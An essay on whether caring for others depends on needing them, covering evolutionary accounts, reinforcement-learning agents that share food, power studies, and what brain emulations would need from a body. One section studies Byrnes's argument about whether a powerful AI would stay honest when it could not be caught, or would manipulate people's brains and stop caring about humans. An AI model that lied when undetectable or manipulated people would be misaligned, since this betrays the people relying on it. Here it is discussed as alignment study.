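Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has spent decades comparing children with chimpanzees, argues in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) that people came to care about one another because they could not get enough to eat alone. He suggests that several hundred thousand years ago, our ancestors came to rely on food they could only get together, such as large game. A hunter who let his partner starve would have nobody to hunt with, and if he took the whole carcass, nobody would choose him again. Evolution therefore favoured people who felt sympathy for their partners and thought that those who had shared the work deserved a share of the meat. Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended these attitudes to their whole group and turned them into rules.

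Tomasello draws on a model by the biologist Gilbert Roberts, in which it pays to help someone when

s × B > C

Here C is what the helper gives up, B is how much the other person benefits, and s is the helper's stake in that person's welfare. If a hunter loses half as much as his partner does when the partner goes hungry, s is 0.5. For an enhanced person who needs nobody, s is close to zero.

Experiments with children fit the hypothesis. Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues (2011) gave pairs of three-year-olds rewards that ended up unequally divided. The luckier child usually evened them out if the two had pulled ropes together to get the rewards, but much less often if the rewards were already there when they arrived. Working together made little difference to whether chimpanzees shared. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with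 arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The children calmed down as much when somebody else helped the adult as when they helped, which suggests that they wanted the adult to get help, whoever got the credit.

None of this can show what happened among early humans. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy gives more weight to shared childcare than to hunting. Both accounts use need to explain why the motive evolved, but they don't establish whether it would last without need. Tomasello thinks the resulting sympathy is genuine and arises without calculating what the other person might do in return. The three-year-olds shared after the rope-pulling was over, when they no longer needed their partner to get the reward.

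### Agents that share food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used simulated agents that learned by trial and error to test whether need alone could teach sharing, without a motive that evolution had already supplied. They based the simplest test on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to a neighbour through a mesh.

Two agents each have either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 0.1 chance of dropping to low unless it gets food, and its energy then stays low until it is fed. Only one agent can act. It can eat the food, which makes its own energy high, or pass it to its partner, which makes the partner's energy high.

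The actor's drive depends on how desirable each state is. Yoshida and Man gave high energy a desirability of 0.95 and low energy one of 0.05, and took the negative logarithm:

drive when high = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05

drive when low = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

As in the earlier equation for hunger, reward is a fall in drive. The researchers trained four versions of the actor. One regulated only its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy. The third could not see it, but had half its partner's drive added to its own:

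D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

The fourth could see its partner's energy and had the added term.

Suppose that the actor's energy is high and its partner is hungry. If the actor eats, it is certain to stay high. If it passes the food, it runs a 0.1 chance of dropping, which on average costs it 0.1 × (3.00 − 0.05) ≈ 0.29. The partner's drive falls by about 2.94, and half of that, 1.47, counts for the actor if it has the added term. Without the term, the actor pays 0.29 and gets nothing. Looking one step ahead, the whole choice comes out like this:

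| Actor's energy | Partner's energy | Cost to actor of passing | Gain from the added term | Better choice with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.29 | 1.47 | Pass |
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.15 | Eat |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 1.47 | Eat |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.15 | Eat |

The trained agents behaved much as this predicts. Those that regulated only their own energy hardly ever shared food, whether or not they could see the partner's need. Those with the added term kept both agents alive. They passed food mainly when the partner needed it, but if they could not see when it was hungry, they passed food often as a precaution.

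The agents that saw a hungry partner and kept eating resemble the sociopaths Byrnes described. The researchers chose a weight of 0.5, but in the first row of the table, any weight above 0.1 makes passing worthwhile.

But the actor in this test never needs its partner, so the test provides little evidence about Tomasello's hypothesis. In a more relevant test, two agents move freely around a two-dimensional field and can collect, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy falls too low cannot move, and will starve unless the other feeds it. Accidents can also immobilise either agent. Each therefore has a reason to keep the other alive, but this mutual dependence was not enough for agents to learn to share without the added term.

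But I think this was a weak test of mutual dependence. An accident hit each agent only about once in 2,000 steps. The agents also discounted a reward by 1% for every step of delay, so a rescue 500 steps away was worth less than 1% of an immediate one. Partner choice is central to Tomasello's account, but with only two agents, neither could leave a selfish partner for a better one. More patient agents that could choose their partners might have learned to share out of self-interest.

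The added term shows that a motive of this kind is enough to produce sharing, and that knowing about a need is not enough by itself. The programmers wrote the motive in, so the result can't show where people's concern for others came from. It also doesn't show that human brains work this way.

The simulations suggest that an enhanced person might become more generous. The weight of 0.5 in the agent's drive plays the same part as the stake s in Roberts's model, but the weight is part of the agent rather than of the agent's situation. If she kept the weight after her stake had gone, she would be more generous than before, because she would no longer risk going hungry herself. In the first row of the table, what she loses by giving would fall from 0.29 to zero, and what she gains would still be 1.47. Her own drive would stay constant, so only meeting other people's needs could reward her. This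 all depends on whether the brain reduces the weight when the stake shrinks.

### Does power weaken concern for others?

Studies of power come closest to testing this, since powerful people depend less on those around them. The psychologist Dacher Keltner and his colleagues proposed in 2003 that power makes people pursue their own goals more freely and pay less attention to others. In a 2008 study by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues, 118 students, in pairs, told each other about times when they had suffered. Those who generally felt more powerful felt less distress and less compassion in response to their partner's story. But people who feel little compassion may find it easier to become powerful.

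Experiments that try to make people feel powerful have a poor replication record. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 people to remember either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a capital E on their own forehead. A third of those who had remembered having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. Many Labs 3, a replication project at about 20 universities, found practically no difference. (Philip Zimbardo's famous Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is no better as evidence, because recordings show that the organisers encouraged the guards to be harsh.)

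Wealth also makes people less dependent on others. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians, and that richer people lied and cheated more in laboratory tasks. But Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) analysed several large surveys and found that people of higher social class were, if anything, more likely to give, volunteer and help. James Andreoni and colleagues (2021) delivered misaddressed letters to rich and poor households in the Netherlands. The rich households returned more of them, though returning a letter is easier for people with fewer worries.

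Real control over other people's money may affect how people treat others more than a feeling of power does. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some volunteers leaders who decided how to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that when people felt powerful, those who cared little about being moral took more from a shared pool, while those who cared a great deal took less. Their samples were small, so the finding needs a large replication.

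On this evidence, a brief feeling of power has little reliable effect on how people treat others, while actual power gives selfish people more chances to act selfishly. Neither finding shows that considerate people stop caring. But nobody has run an experiment on people who need no one, since even the powerful volunteers went home to people who could be angry with them.

### What history can show

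Kings and dictators held more power than any participant in a laboratory study, often for decades, and many became cruel. But we can't learn from their history how often power makes a decent person cruel, because those who seize power are often ruthless to begin with. Hereditary monarchs are a better sample, since they did not have to fight for their position, but most of them grew up among people who obeyed and flattered them. All these rulers also still needed soldiers, cooks and doctors, and some of their cruelty came from fear of those people, which an invulnerable person would not feel.

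Slavery shows that needing people does not guarantee treating them well. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers for almost everything they had, and beat them to make them work. They could do this because their dependence did not give the workers power. MacIntyre's hope that people will be generous once they acknowledge that they need help therefore requires more than the need itself.

Britain's abolition of the slave trade is evidence that people can care about others they do not need. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions on behalf of people who could do nothing for them in return. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's sixty-year campaign to suppress the Atlantic trade cost almost 2% of its national income a year. But the campaigners had learned their morals in families, churches and towns where people did need one another, and they won the approval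 of other campaigners. Their example therefore does not show whether such concern would last in someone who had never needed anybody or no longer cared what anybody thought.

### Honesty when nobody can catch you

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, asks whether good behaviour depends on some chance of getting caught. He is writing about a future AI with drives modelled on Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Such an AI might become far more powerful than the people it learned from. The same question arises for an enhanced person, and Byrnes lists power imbalances among the risks that brain emulations would share. He was undecided for a long time, and sets out the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

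The pessimist begins with Byrnes's own honesty. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. The picture comes to mind because discovery is at least possible. A simple way to put this is that a person stays honest while

chance of discovery × cost of discovery + pride in honesty > gain from lying

Suppose a lie would benefit Ana by 10 units and being found out would harm her by 100. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected harm is 20 units, which is more than the benefit, so the risk alone is enough to keep her honest. If she became so capable that the chance fell to 0.1%, the expected harm would be 0.1 units, and only her pride could keep her honest. A pessimist would add that a very powerful mind that wanted admiration could get it by altering people's brains.

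The optimist replies that people can take pride in living up to the standards of an imaginary audience, such as a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash it. The pessimist answers that such pride lasts only if real approval and real risk occasionally renew it, since people start to think and act badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that engineers might be able to build a mind that needed less renewal.

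The pessimist doubts that care for others would survive, whether or not a mind keeps learning from feedback. If it keeps adjusting its sense of right and wrong, new technology will eventually put it in situations where the feedback rewards the wrong things. If it stops adjusting, the old lessons will lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

The optimist then argues that Byrnes's honesty seems to come mainly from pride in being honest and correct, not from fear of what others will think. Byrnes dislikes lying even to people who would not mind, and he will happily annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. Someone held back only by fear would wait for a plan that could not fail.

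Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this "only happens in a certain kind of setup". He thinks it depends on where a person's pride in the virtue came from. For example, one man might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires love wine, and another because he loves the taste. Byrnes believes his own honesty is like the second man's expertise, because it grew out of a dislike of feeling confused. A person who became honest to please admired friends may have learned only to seem honest, which is easier.

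Parking in New York provides some evidence for both sides. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that Kuwait's diplomats each ran up about 250 unpaid tickets a year, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. When the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%. Most of the violations had therefore happened because diplomats could get away with them, but some diplomats had obeyed the rules without any threat. However, those diplomats had colleagues and careers to think of, and parking properly takes little effort. It is still unclear how much an honest person would give up to stay honest if no one could ever find out.

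### When other people no longer seem alike

An enhanced person might keep her capacity for sympathy but stop applying it to us. Byrnes raises this worry about AI in the same essay. In his account, sympathy is triggered by innate detectors that reliably respond to family members and never to bacteria. People differ on the cases in between, and may start to care about bees after reading an essay or because their friends do. Byrnes has also pointed out that people can shut out someone whose suffering is unpleasant to think about. A person who did not need others would lose little by doing so.

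People feel less for creatures that are less like them. Aurélien Miralles and colleagues (2019) showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of living things and asked which they felt they understood better and which they would rather save. On average, people felt less empathy and compassion for species whose ancestors had separated from ours longer ago.

The comparison with animals may be too gloomy, because an enhanced person would differ from others mainly in her abilities. Ordinary people would still have faces and voices like those she grew up with, and they would include her parents. She would also remember being an ordinary person, while people have no memory of being another kind of animal.

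A bigger problem may be that an enhanced person's feelings would no longer resemble other people's. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man's agents could not see a partner's energy directly. Each agent showed its state through something like a facial expression, and learned to read its partner's expression by first learning to read its own. In one test, pairs with the added term survived for more than 2,000 steps on average, compared with about 350 when the actor could read its partner but had no reason to care. The added term worked this well because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. When the actor had not learned to read its own expression, pairs with the term survived for a shorter time, though still much longer than pairs without it. So an enhanced person who misread others might still help them, but less effectively.

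An upload could have more trouble recognising people. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, a three-second sentence from Ben would last 50 minutes, and his face would hardly seem to move. Detectors that evolved to respond to a person walking or talking might not respond to him. Unless the upload slowed down to his speed, its concern for him would have to rely mostly on memory and imagination.

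## How much of the body a brain emulation would have to include

Anyone who built an upload would have to decide which signals from the body its brain should receive, how accurate they should be and who should set their levels. Muscles and bones are probably the easy part, though supporters of uploading often treat the whole body that way. Simulating the body's chemistry may not take much computing either, but researchers still know too little about how the brain responds to it.

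### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan for uploading that people in the field still use. The upload consists of three programs. One runs the copied brain, another turns its nerve signals into movements and sends sensations back, and a third simulates the surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the brain enough of the right information to function, from a convincing one, which feels much like the original. The first uploads would need only an adequate body, and they thought that the computers of 2008 could already simulate one. They treat hunger as almost optional, writing that simple models of nutrients and hormones would do if anyone wanted the upload to respond realistically to food.

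The blood also brings the brain salt, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation would need some of this chemistry. They put the number of small compounds in the body at 2,000 to 2,500, and note that the levels mostly change no faster than once a second. In one of their more detailed brain models, the neurons have 10¹⁵ separate compartments. If a computer updated each compartment every tenth of a millisecond, and each compound once a second, the work would be

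brain: 10¹⁵ × 10,000 = 10¹⁹ updates a second

body chemistry: 2,500 × 1 = 2,500 updates a second

Even if the computer tracked every compound separately in a million parts of the body, the chemistry would take less than a billionth of the computation. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's judgement that the body's chemistry would be relatively simple. They add that it would be more complex if the model had to include interactions between proteins, because the human body has about 650,000 of them. A computer might handle that many too, but someone would first have to measure how each one works.

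Sandberg and Bostrom worry more about what these chemicals do inside the brain. Neuromodulators are substances, such as dopamine and many hormones, that change how readily neurons respond. Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "probably crucial" to model all their interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. So even if a gland is easy to simulate, it may be very hard to work out what its hormone does to each kind of neuron.

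They also suggest that an emulation is accurate enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise, because nobody could then tell its behaviour from something the original might have done. For hormones, this standard works only over short periods. A cortisol level that is 10% too high for a few hours would be lost among the ordinary ups and downs, but the same error every day for ten years might act like a mild illness. An upload's average hormone levels would therefore have to be more accurate than its levels at any one moment.

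### What a wiring map leaves out

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's progress since the roadmap. It uses "simulation" for a model that produces the same behaviour as the original, and "emulation" for one that produces it through the same internal causes. A language model trained on Ana's diary is a simulation. It might write convincingly in her style about her friend Ben, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of Ana would remember the holiday, or know that it couldn't remember it.

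An upload's brain could be an emulation while its pancreas was only a simulation, a few lines of code that released the right amount of insulin after each meal. The only people who would object to this in principle are those who think, like Man and Damasio, that the body must really be able to fail.

Zanichelli and his co-authors also set a minimum standard for calling something a brain emulation in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their review. They require nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and enough speed to capture individual spikes. Neuromodulation is not on the list, so a model without any hormones could qualify. They stress that meeting the minimum does not make an emulation faithful, and their review does not cover the preservation of personality. They found that models still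 largely omit neuromodulation, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

The worm *C. elegans* shows why a better map of the synapses would not solve this. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Electron microscope images show where one neuron forms a synapse with another, but they show almost nothing of the signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids, away from the synapses. These drift through the tissue and act on any cell that has a matching receptor, so one neuron can influence another that it never touches. Hormones in the blood do the same over longer distances.

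To find the missing links, researchers have to work out which cells make each substance and which have a receptor for it. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for the worm's monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and found that a few neurons signal to many others. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, drafted a similar map for neuropeptides and found it dense with connections. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, as many as it has neurons.

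These links affect how the worm's brain works from moment to moment. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on single neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neuropeptides carried some of them within seconds. They caution that signaling by drifting peptides may suit a very small animal and may be slower or weaker in a large brain. That is a fair reason not to apply the peptide results directly to people, but it applies less to hormones, which the human bloodstream carries to the whole brain in about a minute.

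### Flies and worms in simulated bodies

In September 2026, after the release of a new map of the male fly's nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that the fly in one game had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

The more serious models have bodies but hardly any body chemistry. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the demonstration from March. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes taste and touch signals from the virtual body to the brain model, then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a real fly's body. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron the program reads should affect turning, speed or grooming. The team acknowledges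 that hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing, so this fly can't lose interest in sugar after a meal.

Worm models are incomplete in a different way. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that one of the most complete, which crawls towards a target in a lifelike zigzag, includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also control a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. Software connecting the network to the body had learned to turn the network's signals into leg movements.

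It can be hard to tell what the brain contributes to behaviour, as a disagreement this autumn shows. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a fly's whole nervous system in a virtual body without training it. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls, but only 18% when its connections were shuffled. A rule that the researchers had written by hand did the steering, so this is weaker evidence for the wiring than it looks. For approaching an odour, the brain model gave the rule a single number for how attractive the odour was.

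Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and switched the rule off. The fly then found no more sources than it would have by wandering at random. With the rule on and the number fixed, a fly with shuffled wiring reached 22.9 sources and one with intact wiring reached 23.5. The rebuilt fly performed worse than the original, and Muñoz Arias had to guess some of the details. But Minnick and colleagues themselves wrote that their result did not show that the connectome computes the turn.

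An upload's friends could make the same mistake. If the software that connected Ana's brain to her virtual body turned her slightly towards familiar faces, her friend Ben might take this for affection.

Muñoz Arias also replaced the fly's muscles with various motors and artificial muscles. A reflex that resists a push on the leg survived in 39 of 40 versions, but walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second. This suggests that the reflex depended mainly on the wiring, while speed depended mainly on the body. Nobody could have known this for certain without making the swap. The wiring alone never produced coordinated walking on six legs, and Muñoz Arias suggests that the lack of neuromodulation may be one reason.

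The models also leave out thirst, so they can't respond to water at one time and ignore it at another. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes water. In Minnick and colleagues' model, water never activated the neuron that extends the proboscis, although it did in the earlier brain model whose settings they borrowed.

The map that Minnick and colleagues used does include some of the body's chemistry. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* (2026) describes hormone-releasing cells in the map and neurons that reach the internal organs. Single neurons running between the brain and the nerve cord often seem able to influence both a movement and the hormone cells or organs that support it. This fits Barrett's claim that the brain's plans for action include plans for the organs. But the map shows only which cells release the hormones, so a modeller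 would still have to find out which neurons the hormones affect.

### What a test of preserved motives would measure

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a way to decide how much detail an emulation needs. Every extra detail requires more data and computing power, and nobody can say in advance which details matter. They would therefore give the person a large set of tests before the scan and give the emulation the same tests afterwards. Engineers could then look for the least demanding model whose scores still matched the person's. Low scores should match too, so a dyslexic person's emulation should also be dyslexic.

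Suggested tests for a brain emulation include tests of memory, planning, language, mazes and understanding other people. Most of these measure what someone can do, so an emulation could pass them all and no longer want to do any of it. Tests of prosocial behaviour come closer to measuring what someone wants, but being helpful to strangers is different from caring about a particular person.

A test of preserved motives would have to measure what Ana gives up for the things she cares about, what she does when nobody prompts her, and whether she still approves of her choices later. It would also have to allow for her ordinary changes of mood. Suppose that before the scan, researchers offer her paid work on thirty afternoons when she could see Ben. The most she would turn down to see him averages $100 and typically varies by about $20. If the upload's figure is $70 one afternoon, that could just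 be a bad day, but if it averages $70 over thirty afternoons, something has changed.

Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading simply because life as an upload is so different. They therefore suggest testing at once, before the shift begins. This would catch errors in the copying, but it would miss a motive that fades over months without the body's signals, which is what the first view predicts. A better design would follow two uploads of the same person, one with a simulated body and one without:

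effect of the missing signals = change without them − change with them

If Ana's figure for Ben fell from $100 to $80 in the upload with a body and to $30 in the upload without one, the new life would account for $20 of the $70 loss in the second upload, and the missing signals for the other $50.

The same method could show which signals matter, but testing every combination of twenty signals, each on or off, would take 2²⁰ versions of Ana, or about a million. Removing the signals one at a time would take only twenty versions, but would miss any signal that has a backup, as the vole experiments may have done. If an upload can suffer, every version is also a person created to test which signals she can do without.

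### Three uploads of Ana

Suppose engineers scan Ana at forty and start three uploads from the same scan. Nobody has done this, so the rest is inference except where it mentions evidence from people.

A scan records the brain's structure but not its activity, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to lose the neuromodulators between the cells. All three Anas would probably have forgotten the time just before the scan. Each should still be herself, because people whose brain activity stopped after they nearly drowned in icy water have recovered with their identity intact. But the engineers would have to fill in the missing neuromodulators, so they would partly determine her first mood.

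The first upload has a simulated body with daily rhythms, hunger and stress responses. In the first hour her heart races as she realises where she is, her cortisol rises, and she asks for Ben. She finds it difficult to move. Some learning takes place in the spinal cord, so Sandberg and Bostrom think she might be almost paralysed for months if the engineers gave her a standard cord instead of copying her own.

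After a month she has been hungry perhaps ninety times, and small errors in the emulation begin to affect her behavior. If her ghrelin rises an hour early, she snacks. If her stress response takes too long to settle, she is short with Ben. These errors change her drives and mood, and an engineer could correct them much as a doctor adjusts a dose of thyroid hormone.

After a decade she is fifty. In a living body she would probably be close to menopause, so the engineers must decide whether her simulated ovaries should age. If the ovaries do not age, she will have had the hormones of a forty-year-old for ten years, which no woman has had before. She should still have recognisably human motives, but it would be hard to tell which of her changes came from her body, because she has also spent those ten years at work, among friends and perhaps in competition with other uploads.

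The second upload's bodily state is fixed at midday, when she has just eaten, her pulse is steady and her hormones are at a calm level. A real body would change little in the first hour, so she should seem entirely herself during that time. If someone tells her that her mother is ill, she is upset but her heart does not pound. Patients with autonomic failure experience something similar.

Trouble probably starts that night, because the engineers have copied the brain's main clock, which is in the hypothalamus. The clock runs on to midnight while every signal from the body stays as it was at noon, so she might feel permanently jet-lagged. The engineers would also have to decide whether the pineal gland counts as brain or body, since it lies inside the skull but releases the hormone melatonin into the blood.

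Together, the homeostatic equation and Byrnes's theory predict that after a month she will be losing interest in dinner but will still want to see Ben, as long as her arousal can still rise. There is no human evidence to test this prediction, because no patient has ever had every hormone held constant.

Cells often become less sensitive to a signal that never changes, so the effect of a constant level can weaken over time. An engineer might easily leave this detail out, but Ana's decade depends on it. If her neurons adapt, noon will gradually stop feeling like noon, and nobody can say what it will feel like instead. If they cannot adapt, she will stay calm and full for ten years, and her love for Ben will have to last without a pounding heart when he is late or the relief in her body when he arrives.

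**The third upload receives nothing from a body.** In the first hour, the difficulty is that a missing signal means different things depending on the nerve. Pressure sensors in the arteries fire faster as blood pressure rises, so if they stop firing, the brainstem responds as though the pressure had collapsed. Oxygen sensors fire faster as oxygen runs out, so if they stop firing, the brain receives the same input as when breathing is easy. Missing leptin is a sign of starvation. Ana's brain would respond as though she were bleeding to death, breathing easily and starving, all at once. She might feel terror, or surprisingly little, since much of the alarm would normally reach her through organs she no longer has.

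The engineers would probably step in at this point. They could supply healthy values for the missing signals, which would turn her into the second upload. Or they could disable the circuits that respond to the signals, which would mean editing her drives.

If the engineers did neither, Ana's first month could go badly. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1960s experiment in which people deprived of sensation or movement seemed to develop problems with thinking and perception within days. She might avoid these problems if she could still see, hear and move. But if the engineers had modelled how her neurons respond to thyroid hormone and cortisol, a month without either hormone might leave her as apathetic as a patient with untreated pituitary failure.

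Nobody has evidence about the effects of a decade of this. Even if she had stopped caring about Ben by then, the cause would be unclear, because caring may need a body, but ten years of false alarms might also make anyone care less.

### Someone has to choose the settings

Someone would have to choose the hormone levels in Ana's simulated body. The obvious choice is to copy her own, which would mean measuring them for months before the scan, through meals, bad nights, arguments and menstrual cycles. If she were grieving during those months, she might have the stress hormones of grief permanently. Without such measurements, engineers would have to use averages, which might change her appetite.

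Other people would have an interest in the settings too. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality, and warn that cheap ones could make people prone to mental illness. They suggest laws that set a minimum standard and give uploads ownership of the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies. An employer who ran Ana on its own machines might decide how hungry, tired or frightened she should be able to get. Owning the hardware would help prevent that, but she would still have to choose the settings herself.

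Engineers who left hormones out of the model would still be choosing hormone levels implicitly. An emulation needs a strength for every connection between its neurons, and in a living brain those strengths vary with the hormones around them. The strengths the engineers enter will therefore match some levels of cortisol, oestradiol and thyroid hormone better than others, even if nobody knows which.
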